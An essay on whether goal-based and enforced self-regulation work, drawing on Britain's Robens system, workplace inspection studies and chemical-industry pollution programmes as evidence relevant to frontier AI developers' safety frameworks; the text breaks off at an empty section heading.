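# Does Goal-Based Self-Regulation Work for Fast-Moving Hazardous Technologies?

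## What is goal-based self-regulation, and where did it come from?

Under goal-based self-regulation, the state sets safety outcomes for dangerous work and companies choose how to achieve them. Often companies also write their own rules and answer to a public agency for following them. Britain adopted this approach for nearly all its workplaces in 1974, after a committee led by Lord Robens, chairman of the state-owned National Coal Board, argued that detailed safety law was failing. Many countries have since adopted or adapted the British system (Ashton, *Why Robens?*, 2022).

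The approach now matters for artificial intelligence too. Since 2023, several frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have published safety frameworks, which are their own policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from those models. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which the company promises stronger precautions. Because the technology changes within months and has a short safety record, much of the evidence on how far to rely on these frameworks comes from older industries that wrote their own rules.

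### Five ways to regulate one machine

Prescriptive regulation specifies the precautions a factory must take. For a power press, a machine that stamps metal parts and can take off a hand, the law requires a guard over the moving parts and a lock that stops the press whenever the guard is open. An inspector can see whether the guard is there, and if it is missing, the factory has broken the law even if no one got hurt.

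Goal-based regulation sets the required outcome and lets the employer choose how to achieve it. For example, an employer who must protect a press operator's hands may use a guard, a light beam that stops the press, or a mechanical feed that keeps hands away. The employer can look for a better or cheaper method, but the inspector's job is harder because she has to judge whether the chosen method is good enough.

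Under management-based regulation, the employer must work out how the press could injure someone, write a plan and follow it. An employer commits an offence by having no plan or by ignoring the one it has. A factory could comply by faithfully following a mediocre plan.

Voluntary self-regulation has no legal force. A trade association might publish a code on press guards, and a member who ignored it would risk a reprimand or expulsion. Enforced self-regulation also starts from a company's own rules, but a public agency approves them and the law punishes breaches. If a company's rule is that a fitter tests the lock before every shift, skipping the test is an offence once the agency has approved the rule, even though no statute mentions it.

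Actual regimes mix these types, and people call nearly all of them "self-regulation". For any regime, it helps to ask who writes the detailed rules, who can punish the company, and for what.

### The Robens Report

Barbara Castle, the Labour employment secretary, appointed the Robens committee in May 1970. About 1,000 people a year were dying at work in Britain and half a million were being injured. In *Safety and Health at Work*, Robens and colleagues (1972) acknowledged that the yearly death rate in factories had fallen from 17.5 per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the century to 4.5 in the 1960s. But they saw no clear trend in deaths within the 1960s, and reported accidents had risen during the first half of that decade. They suspected that the old methods had stopped producing improvements.

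The committee's first complaint was that there was too much law. It argued that nine groups of statutes, with nearly 500 sets of subordinate rules, led people to think of safety as something that inspectors supplied. It believed that "the most important single reason for accidents at work is apathy", and that more rules and more inspectors would make it worse. The committee cited its two years of deliberations, rather than any measurement, as support for this claim.

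The evidence that technology had outpaced the rules was better. Regulations from 1921 still covered a lead-making process that nobody used any more, and the rules for chemical works dated from 1922, long before modern petrochemical plants. A new regulation under the main factory and office statutes took five years on average from first draft to law, and one took fifteen. Much of the law also didn't address the actual causes of accidents. Factory inspectors watched 140 building sites for six months in 1966 and counted 270 reportable accidents, of which only 50 clearly involved a breach of the regulations. Most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

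But the committee also had striking evidence for prescription from power presses. After specific regulations for these machines were introduced in 1965, reported accidents at the presses they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. Robens and colleagues accepted this as strong, if not conclusive, evidence that such rules can work. They suggested that the choice between a regulation and a code of practice should depend partly on whether the problem and the precautions can be described precisely, and whether either is likely to change soon. Power presses clearly suit regulation by this test, because they are old machines that injure people in well-known ways. The test seems a better guide to when goal-based rules make sense than anything in the report about apathy.

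The committee proposed "a more effectively self-regulating system". One statute would set out the basic duties of employers and workers. Regulations under it would state objectives wherever possible, and the technical detail would go into codes of practice, which experts could revise quickly. The committee cited the asbestos regulations of 1969 as a model. They required employers to keep dangerous dust away from workers, and a separate note from the inspectorate gave the figures. A single national authority would replace the five departments and seven inspectorates that shared the work in England.

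Robens and colleagues wanted industry to deal with more of its own problems so that officials could concentrate on the serious ones. For high-hazard sites, such as bulk stores of dangerous chemicals, they favoured licences, which an agency can refuse or withdraw, rather than leaving operators to regulate themselves.

The Trades Union Congress opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care, and wanted more inspectors and higher fines. According to Ashton, who draws on archival work by the historian Christopher Sirrs, the committee quickly dismissed the case for more inspectors and fines and took much of its thinking from the government department that sponsored it. *Accidents and Apathy* (Sirrs, 2015) also records later criticism of the committee. The legal scholar Robert Baldwin called its view of rules and enforcement "almost a starry-eyed one", and Patrick Kinnersly,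 writing in 1973, attacked the assumption that employers and workers have the same interest in preventing accidents. Kinnersly's objection is more fundamental, because it applies wherever a guard protects the operator of a press from injury but reduces the employer's output by slowing the machine.

Robens was an awkward champion for the idea because he had been running the Coal Board in 1966, when one of its waste tips slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. The official inquiry criticised him heavily. His committee told employers to look first to their own attitudes, so it is not quite fair to read "apathy" as a way of blaming injured workers, as some readers did.

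### The Act of 1974

A Conservative minister, Maurice Macmillan, presented the report to the House of Commons on 19 July 1972 (Hansard, 1972), and Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act two years later under Labour. *Unravelling the maze* (Myers, 2022), a review by former officials of the safety regulator, traces what became of the committee's recommendations. Section 2 of the Act sets out employers' general duties. It also requires employers to write a safety policy and consult their workers, so the Act is partly management-based as well as goal-based. Section 7 places a lesser duty of care on employees. Sections 16 and 17 let the new authority approve codes of practice and let courts treat them as evidence of what the law requires, so an approved code carries more weight than a voluntary one.

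The authority was split into the Health and Safety Commission, which made policy and had seats for both employers and unions, and the Health and Safety Executive, which employed the inspectors. Inspectors gained the power to issue improvement notices, which order an employer to fix a fault by a set date, and prohibition notices, which stop the work. The Act also covered people the old statutes had left out. Robens and colleagues put their number at five million, while Sirrs, using a later official count, gives eight million.

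Two details in Myers's account show where the design was fragile. The Executive at first refused to give businesses a template for the written safety policy, because officials believed the value lay in thinking through the hazards and feared that businesses would simply copy a template. It later issued guidance, mainly for smaller firms. The committee had also wanted companies to publish their accident figures in their annual reports. The Act gave ministers the power to require this, but they never used it, and the power was repealed in 1985.

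Clayton (2003) finds it somewhat ironic that the committee set out to replace a system shaped by an older economy, since its own system may now also belong to an older economy. The committee's system relied on large employers and strong unions, and Myers notes that Britain now has fewer of both.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

No employer could remove every risk, so British law requires only what is "reasonably practicable", a phrase found in most of the duties in the 1974 Act. According to the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable*, older cases still guide its meaning, and the leading one concerned a coal mine.

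In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued the Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every underground travelling road. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless it could prove that the work was not reasonably practicable, as the advice charity CASCAIDr (2017) explains. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. The owner was excused only if there was a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

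Suppose a factory has 100 workers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of dying in a certain kind of accident. A new safety measure would halve that risk for 20 years.

- Expected deaths without the measure: 100 × 20 × 1/10,000 = 0.2
- Expected deaths averted by halving the risk: 0.1
- Value of averting them, at £2 million per death: £200,000
- Ceiling on spending, with a disproportion factor of 3: £600,000

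The employer must adopt the measure if it costs up to £600,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would set the limit at £200,000, so the legal test requires more spending on safety. For example, a measure costing £500,000 is compulsory even though its cost is two and a half times the benefit. The £2 million and the factor of 3 are assumptions, and Asquith did not put a number on "gross".

The result depends heavily on the estimate of yearly risk. If that risk is 1 in 100,000, the ceiling falls to £60,000 and the employer may refuse the £500,000 measure. The employer makes this calculation first. Decades of accident counts would expose a bad estimate for power presses, but a new hazard has no such record, so an inspector who doubts the company's estimate may have little evidence to challenge it.

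### Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation

Under the 1974 Act a company's internal safety rules do not themselves become law. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed to change that. His starting point, in Braithwaite (1982), *Enforced Self-Regulation*, was that companies are often better than governments at finding their own violations. At one drug factory in Australia, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector, for one day a year, with advance warning. But being able to catch violations is different from wanting to, and Braithwaite expected companies to ignore their own inspectors once compliance became expensive. His scheme tries to keep the ability and supply the motive:

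1. The company writes rules that fit its own plant and hazards.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups may comment, and the rules may not fall below minimum standards in legislation.
3. An internal compliance group monitors the company and recommends discipline for violators.
4. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency. Failing to report is a crime.
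5. The agency audits the compliance group, makes some inspections of its own and prosecutes breaches of the approved rules.

Small firms that could not sustain an independent compliance group would stay under direct government inspection.

Braithwaite knew of no industry that had the complete scheme, but he found its parts in use. Airlines wrote the operating procedures for each new route, and the aviation authority approved them and punished departures from them. American coal mines wrote their own plans for supporting the roof. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sent a mine official to prison for 60 days for not following the approved plan. It was the only such imprisonment Braithwaite knew of.

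He acknowledged that the proposal had weaknesses. Company lawyers would go over the draft rules more closely than any civil servant, and some loopholes would get through. He had "no satisfactory answer" to this, except that businesses find ways round every system and that simple rules for one company might offer fewer loopholes than complex rules for all. The compliance group's independence could not be fully guaranteed either, because managers can always make its members' working lives miserable. He thought direct access to the chief executive or the board would help, and he had found drug companies where the compliance staff often got their way. This evidence came from interviews, mostly with people inside the industry, and he left several hard questions to later research.

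Approving a plan takes more work when the agency hasn't seen a similar one before. Officials told Braithwaite that they could clear most mine plans with a couple of days' work, but that an innovative one might take thirty. He expected the same pattern in aviation, with quick approval for flights from New York to London, and hoped that anything unusual would get painstaking scrutiny. He partly blamed a failure of that scrutiny for the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand flight over Antarctica with 257 people aboard. An industry in which most plans are new would therefore need a much larger and more expert agency.

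### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Braithwaite and the economist and lawyer Ian Ayres asked how an agency should respond when a company breaks the rules. They revised the 1982 proposal as one chapter of a wider theory, whose best-known part is the enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, she sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one. Near the top she suspends the company's licence, and at the top she revokes it. She moves up while the company resists and back down when it cooperates. The pyramid narrows towards the top because she should need the harsher responses less often.

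The reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games, in which each side's best move depends on what the other did last time. A regulator who can only persuade has no way to put pressure on a company that refuses to listen. A regulator whose only sanction is closure has little more influence, because nobody believes she will shut a factory over one missing guard. With a full ladder of sanctions, the next step is always believable, and most companies comply while the regulator is still on the lower steps. Robens and colleagues had seen part of this problem twenty years earlier. Prosecution was slow and the fines were too small to trouble large firms, so they proposed the improvement and prohibition notices as intermediate steps.

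Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. Self-regulation is at the base, followed by enforced self-regulation, and then by direct government rules with increasingly automatic punishment. An industry that abuses the freedom it has at one level moves up to the next.

Both pyramids need a regulator who can detect breaches, is able and willing to escalate, and has time to do so. A factory that ignores a warning about its press can receive a notice the following month, and the harm in between, though serious, is limited. Where the first bad failure could kill hundreds of people, the regulator may not get the chance to escalate before it happens. Licensing has an advantage over escalation for such plants, because the agency can examine the precautions before the plant opens.

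## Did Britain's Robens system make work safer?

Deaths from accidents at work in Great Britain have fallen by about four-fifths since Parliament passed the 1974 Act. Much of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because the death rate was already dropping and the most dangerous industries were about to shrink. The evidence that goal-based rules helped is weak. There is better evidence that inspections make work safer, especially those that end in a penalty, though most of it comes from the United States.

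### The death count since 1974

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts deaths from work accidents every year. The HSE figures in the table for 1981 and for years after 1988/89 come from HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The other HSE figures come from Statista's *Number of fatal injuries to workers in Great Britain* (2023).

| Year | Deaths | Coverage and events |
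|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 651 | Employees only |
| 1980 | 440 | Employees only |
| 1981 | 495 | Self-employed people included from this year |
| 1985 | 471 | |
| 1988/89 | 609 | Includes the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster |
| 2005/06 | 217 | |
| 2024/25 | 128 | |
| 2025/26 | 126 | Provisional |

Employee deaths fell by a third between 1974 and 1980, about as much as in all of the 1960s. Progress then stalled, and the 1985 total was only 5% below the 1981 total. The decline later resumed, but it has slowed since about 2010. The latest rate is 0.37 deaths per 100,000 workers.

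These figures exclude disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to chemicals and dust at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number of workers killed in accidents. Because these illnesses can take decades to develop, today's deaths are weak evidence of how well employers now control dust and chemicals. The accident count is a better guide to current practice, but it covers only a small part of the harm.

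In 2014 HSE cited the fall in yearly workplace deaths since 1974, from just over 650 to 133, as a sign of the Act's enormous impact, according to HSM's *British workplaces among safest in the world*. But HSE also reports that about 4,400 employees a year died at work in the early 1900s. If that figure is right, deaths had already fallen by 85% before the Act, although that fall took about seventy years and the later one took forty.

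### What would have happened without the Act?

The most careful attempt to answer this comes from a former chief statistician of HSE, Spence (2022), in *What difference did Robens make*. He used death rates, since the number of people in work had grown by about 30%, and averaged three years at each end so that one bad year could not distort the result. Between the mid-1970s and the late 2010s the rate fell by 88%, or 4.8% a year. In the 1960s it had fallen by 3.5% a year. Over 45 years the two rates compare as follows:

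- Actual fall: 88%, which leaves 12% of the original death rate
- Fall at the 1960s pace: 1 − 0.965^45 = 80%, which leaves 20%

So if the old trend had continued, Britain would have seen most of the improvement without any new law. The remaining gap still matters, because a death rate at 12% of its old level is 40% lower than one at 20%. But ten years of data are a weak basis for a 45-year projection. Spence warns that the 1960s figures were also collected differently, and they leave out the fifth of the workforce that safety law did not yet cover. Those workers may have gained the most from the Act, but the old figures can't be used to check.

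Meanwhile, people moved into safer jobs. Manufacturing's share of employment fell from 26.9% in 1974 to 7.6% in 2016, while services grew from 60.8% to 83.6%. In the late 1960s about 150 workers a year died in mines and quarries alone, roughly as many as died in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Spence cites a 2005 study by the Warwick Institute for Employment Research that estimated the effect of such changes on non-fatal injuries. Reported injury rates fell by about a third between 1986 and 2003, and the change in occupations alone would have cut them by about 20%, which is some 60% of the improvement. Regulation can explain only part of the remaining 40%, because better machinery and other changes in those years also contributed.

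Several other countries improved at a similar pace. Spence found that death rates fell by 4.4% a year in France, 4.5% in Spain, 4.6% in Canada and 4.7% in Poland, over periods of 33 to 41 years. The rate fell by 7.2% a year in Germany from 1990 to 2015, but by only 1.1% a year in the United States from 1992 to 2018. Poland nearly matched the British rate even though it was under communist rule until 1989.

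Britain has a low rate of deaths at work. In 2018 the United Kingdom's rate, adjusted for its mix of industries, was 0.61 per 100,000 employees, against a European Union average of 1.17. According to HSE (2026), a new comparison with 35 countries also supports Britain's position as one of the safest places to work, though the results are model estimates and should not be used to rank countries. But Britain already compared well with other countries in the statistics that the Robens committee published in 1972, so its present position is not good evidence that the committee's proposals made work safer.

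Spence's case for the Act rests mainly on the rate of non-fatal injuries, which rose by 1.2% a year in the 1960s but fell by 4.0% a year between 1986/87 and 2019/20. The fall was faster than in France, Spain or the United States, though slower than in Germany. He concluded that the new regime helped make workplaces safer, but that he could not judge its effect on ill health from the data.

Spence's conclusion about injuries is reasonable but not secure. The series starts twelve years after the Act, so it misses the period when a new law might have had its greatest effect. He also assumed that none of the other countries had a system like Britain's, without examining their laws. Yet from 1989 European law required employers across the Community to assess their own risks, which makes France, Germany and Spain less useful as examples of countries without such a system.

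### Which companies manage their own safety?

Sandra Dawson and colleagues studied what companies in chemicals, construction and retailing did with their new freedom, which national trends cannot show. In *Safety at Work: The Limits of Self-Regulation* (1988), they concluded that self-regulation depended on outside pressure, from inspectors and trade unions among others, and that this pressure had weakened in the early 1980s. Deaths at work stopped falling in the same years, which fits their account, although much else was changing in British industry at the time.

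In research published in 1993, the legal scholar Hazel Genn interviewed employers and found that large companies with obvious hazards often took the initiative on safety, as the Robens committee had hoped. Many smaller firms waited for an inspector to tell them what to fix, and a general duty gives such firms little to act on between visits.

Two decades later, Safe Work Australia's *The effectiveness of work health and safety interventions by regulators* (2013) reached a similar view from a wider set of studies. It concluded that new regulations are more likely to change practice in businesses that are larger, see their industry as hazardous, or can work out what the rules mean for them. The review covered particular regulations in several countries, not the 1974 Act as a whole, and presented its explanations as a starting point rather than a settled theory.

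Some of the British cases show that firms can be unaware of a rule or have trouble understanding it. Addison and Burgess (2002) asked small businesses about the regulations on lifting and carrying. Awareness was highest in metals and engineering and lowest in food and drink, perhaps because a shop or café manager sees no obvious danger in the work. Swan and colleagues (2002) found that laboratories, which handled biological hazards every day, could apply the rules on them, but other businesses struggled with the technical language.

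Two American cases in the same review suggest that a rule's clarity and authority also matter. Suruda and colleagues (2002) found that deaths from collapsing trenches fell after the government clarified the safety standard and began targeted inspections. Deaths fell even in firms with fewer than 11 employees, which were exempt from routine surprise inspections. The clearer wording may have helped these firms, but worry about the new inspections may also have contributed. In Washington State, Foley and colleagues (2009) studied a rule meant to prevent strains and similar injuries. Injuries fell when the state introduced the rule but began to rise again before its repeal, while industry was campaigning against it. Foley and colleagues thought employers had stopped taking the rule seriously because they expected it to be repealed.

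Self-employed people are an extreme case of the small firm. According to HSE, their death rate over the five years to March 2026 was about three times that of employees. Many work in dangerous trades such as farming and construction, but the gap also appears within the main industries. A roofer who works alone has no safety manager or union representative, and nobody to check a risk assessment.

HSE's reviews of its own work are more favourable. Its study of the construction industry since 2001 describes substantial improvements in safety management and performance, which HSE attributes to the industry's efforts and to its own work with company directors and supply chains. However, HSE is judging itself, and construction firms were also dealing with its inspectors throughout. HSE's *What works in delivering improved health and safety outcomes*, a review of research published since 2002, identifies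 gaps in knowledge about which measures succeed.

### What inspections and penalties add

Inspections are easier to study rigorously than a national law, because an agency inspects only some workplaces each year. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected Californian workplaces with 409 similar ones that were not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%). The cost of injuries fell by 26%, and there was no sign of lost jobs or sales. Since the cost fell more than the number of injuries, inspections may have prevented mainly serious ones.

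This study compared inspected workplaces with others matched by industry, region and other features, because the researchers did not know the full list from which the agency had drawn the inspected ones. It therefore falls short of a randomised trial, though people often describe it as one. In its appraisal, the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as "moderate" for this reason. It also noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes the result more credible.

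The same three researchers later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* summarises the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Being selected for the inspection list cut serious injuries by 3% over about four years. For the workplaces that inspectors actually visited, the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about 7% of the time, so the finding narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

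This estimate is probably too low, because OSHA went on to inspect 24% of the comparison workplaces within three years. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), the published version of the study, puts the effect at 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so each serious injury prevented cost it about $4,250 on the lower estimate and $1,400 on the higher one, excluding what employers spent on improvements. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing better which workplaces to inspect.

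*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled twelve studies from North America and Europe and found a 25% lower risk of injury in inspected workplaces. The results varied too widely for this average to be a good forecast for any one country. The two most recent studies gave a reduction of 11%, close to the figures of Levine and colleagues, so an effect of around 10% seems a safer guide than 25%.

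Penalties appear to matter a great deal to whether inspections reduce injuries. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety regulatory enforcement* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) assessed 43 studies and found strong evidence for three of nine groups of measures. One of the three was inspection that ends in a citation or fine (Institute for Work & Health, *Inspections with penalties linked to lower injuries*, 2015). The chance of an inspection alone had less effect, and more limited evidence suggested that inspections without penalties did not reduce injuries. Part of this difference may arise because inspectors issue penalties where they find faults, and workplaces with many faults have more room to improve.

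Wright, Marsden and Antonelli's 2004 review of HSE's methods found that inspections change behaviour through both advice and enforcement, according to Safe Work Australia. The review suggests that a first visit helps small firms most, because they often do not know what the law requires, while penalties work better on medium and large firms. The evidence on firm size is inconsistent, however. Schubert and colleagues cite research in which repeat violations became more common after inspections in firms with up to 20 employees and less common in those with 250 or more.

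Schubert and colleagues also describe two American findings that cast doubt on whether large companies will regulate themselves. An inspection at one site did not necessarily make the same company's other sites safer. And companies that broke the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. A company with a working internal safety system would apply what it learned at one plant to its others, but these companies seem to have responded to the local inspector instead.

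### What worker representation adds

Workers can watch an employer every day, which no inspectorate can do. From 1977, British regulations let recognised unions appoint safety representatives, but union membership peaked in 1979 and then declined, according to the University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50*.

*Unions, safety committees and workplace injuries* (Reilly et al., 1995) provides the best-known evidence that worker representation reduces injuries. It analysed a 1990 survey of British manufacturers and estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety without consulting workers. It estimated 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000, a reduction of more than half, where unions chose all the workers on a safety committee. The Health and Safety Commission cited this result when it argued for more worker involvement.

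Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004) did not reproduce this finding when they reanalysed the same survey in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 4.5 with a fully union-chosen committee, a difference that was not statistically significant. The original model had used 42 variables to explain injuries at only 432 workplaces, and some categories contained only a few cases, so small changes in the sample could change the results a lot. Even the original figures were weaker evidence for unions than people assumed, because committees with no union-chosen members did almost as well as union-chosen ones, with 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000.

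Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since dangerous workplaces may attract unions. *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) found in a 1998 survey that they did, and that unions then reduced injuries in the workplaces they joined. When Nichols and colleagues allowed for this problem in the same survey, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 with some form of joint arrangement and 36 without. Their other tests gave weaker results or none. They concluded only that employers should not leave safety to management alone, and that no kind of committee had proved better than the others.

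### Did goals or enforcement make the difference?

Critics have long said that the Robens system gives inspectors too small a role. The lawyer Anthony Woolf argued in 1973 that the Robens committee had taken the wrong approach and that the law needed firmer enforcement. In *Regulatory Surrender* (2010), the criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte documented a steep fall in HSE's inspections and prosecutions over the previous decade, and argued that the state was abandoning workers to their employers.

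The injury figures give Tombs and Whyte's argument mixed support. Death rates kept falling through the 2000s while enforcement declined, which counts against it. Around 2010, the improvement slowed or stopped on most of the measures Spence examined, including deaths and non-fatal injuries. That could be a delayed effect of weaker enforcement, but it could also reflect the recession and public spending cuts of those years, or the growing difficulty of reducing already low rates.

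The system's best-known defence is *Reclaiming Health and Safety for All* (2011), a review for the government by Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management. He found no case for radically changing the law, and thought that many of the problems came from how people interpreted and applied it. His main concern was whether regulation placed needless burdens on business. His view that the duties are sound is compatible with Tombs and Whyte's view that too few inspectors enforce them.

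No study has separated the effect of the goals from the effect of enforcement. The 1974 Act introduced general duties, stronger powers for inspectors, a single authority and wider coverage all at once, and any of these could explain a later improvement. Accidents fell sharply under the prescriptive power-press regulations of 1965, which complicates the case for goals, but that is also only a before-and-after comparison, and it covers a single well-understood machine.

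The evidence for enforcement is therefore stronger, but most of the inspection studies come from the United States, where inspectors largely enforce detailed standards. Judging an employer's own method is harder than spotting a missing machine guard, and nobody has used random assignment to test whether inspections work as well under goal-based rules.

The Act probably did change how companies organise safety. According to HSE, UK businesses are more likely than those in other European countries to have a safety policy and to follow it up with a formal risk assessment. Evidence from Genn and Safe Work Australia suggests that the companies most likely to use the freedom the Act gives them well are large, know that their work is dangerous, and have staff who can interpret the law. Even for these companies, the research on penalties gives little reason to think that a regulator can do without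 the power to punish.

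## Do companies that write their own safety plans cause less harm?

American laws that make companies plan how to cut pollution seem to have reduced it somewhat. Voluntary industry schemes have a more mixed record. Members of the chemical industry's scheme polluted more than comparable companies outside it, although they had fewer serious accidents. The nuclear industry's scheme has a much better reputation and a powerful regulator behind it, but its effect on safety is very hard to measure.

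### When should the law require a plan?

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, examined when a regulator should make companies plan instead of telling them what equipment to install or what result to achieve. A regulator can demand a result only if it can measure it at a reasonable cost. It can prescribe equipment only if companies work in much the same way and their technology is stable. Otherwise, the rule will suit few of them or soon be out of date. When a regulator can do neither, companies know far more about their hazards than it does, and a duty to plan makes them use that knowledge.

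In meat processing, for example, American inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. Plants also vary too much to follow one set of equipment rules. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told each plant to identify the steps where it could control contamination, set a limit for each one (a minimum cooking temperature, say), monitor it, and correct any failure.

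Regulators often combine plans with other kinds of rules. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes how the United States regulates pipelines. Engineers understand why buried steel corrodes, so the rules prescribe a standard electrical protection against it. The danger from farmers and builders who dig into a pipe varies from place to place, so each operator must write its own plan for preventing such damage. When the regulator extended planning duties to local gas networks, many small utilities complained that they had too few engineers for this work and would rather have prescriptive rules. Genn's small British employers, who waited for an inspector to tell them what to fix, were in a similar position.

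### Why companies may prefer not to look

A duty to plan can backfire if companies fear what they will find. Coglianese and Lazer illustrate this with a company that has a 10% chance of discovering, through planning, a change that would save it $1 million. The expected saving is $100,000, so the company will plan voluntarily if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance of discovering a change that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the company to make at a cost of $2 million. If planning itself costs $50,000 (a figure added here for illustration), the company's calculation becomes:

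- Expected saving: 10% × $1 million = $100,000
- Expected cost of forced changes: 10% × $2 million = $200,000
- Cost of planning: $50,000
- Overall: an expected loss of $150,000

The company is now better off not looking for hazards. It will write a plan only if the expected penalty for having none is more than $150,000, and it will act on an expensive finding only if the expected penalty for ignoring it is more than $2 million. If the regulator catches only one offender in ten, the fine for ignoring a finding must be more than $20 million. Coglianese and Lazer thought most cases would need enforcement at both stages, because companies usually gain too little from either planning or carrying out the plan.

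Penalties do not solve the whole problem, because a company can leave a hazard out of its plan. Regulators use company plans because the company's experts can spot dangers an inspector would miss, but those are also the dangers the company can most easily hide.

The early years of the American food rules show how much work the regulator still has to do. The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line chosen for inspection was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply.

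The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, because they lacked the expertise to judge the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said in 2002 that they might need five more years to review all the plans in their areas. A plant that changed its process in the meantime could be working from a plan that no qualified official had read. Such delays matter more in an industry that changes quickly.

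### What planning laws did to pollution

A Massachusetts law requires companies that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to study how they use them and plan ways to use less. A planner authorised by the state must certify the plan, but the company does not have to carry it out or show it to the public. Even so, in one survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is encouraging, but the plants were reporting on themselves, and some would have made the changes anyway.

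Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to evaluate planning laws in 14 states. Toxic releases fell by more at plants under these laws than at plants in other states. This is some of the best evidence that requiring companies to plan changes what they do.

*The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* followed nearly 6,500 plants over 16 years and found that state pollution-prevention programmes cut toxic releases by 11% to 15%. This is only a rough guide to the likely effect of planning laws, which overlap with these programmes but are not the same. The gains may shrink over time, because companies tend to make the cheap changes first.

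Both studies have two weaknesses. First, states that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also reduce pollution, such as stronger public concern. Second, companies report their own releases, so a fall in the figures could partly reflect a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can make reported releases go up or down, depending on how well regulators can check the reports.

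Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that American companies were more likely to keep a promise to police themselves when regulators watched them closely. Companies with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, so self-regulation seems to work worst for the companies that most need to improve. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations. This fits research on inspections in Britain and America, in which penalties made a large difference.

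### The chemical industry's club

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failings of careless ones.

The industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as plant safety, pollution and emergency planning, but set no targets for results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

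Member companies assessed their own progress each year, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, also limited the penalties it could impose. One board member described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

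*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used the toxic releases that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, and gave more weight to the more poisonous chemicals. It compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business.

The companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than the rest, and they polluted more than was typical for their line of business. After 1990, members kept improving at about their old pace, while non-members improved faster than before. Pollution across the industry fell by nearly half during the study, so a member could cut its emissions and still fall behind its competitors.

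This finding is sometimes overstated. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it might have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would make them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme made pollution worse, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

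Any voluntary scheme risks attracting the wrong kind of company. Dirty companies have the most to gain from a good name, and a scheme that never expels anyone lets them get one without doing much. If these companies also have poor records of obeying the law, they are the ones Short and Toffel would expect to break their promises.

### More pollution but fewer accidents

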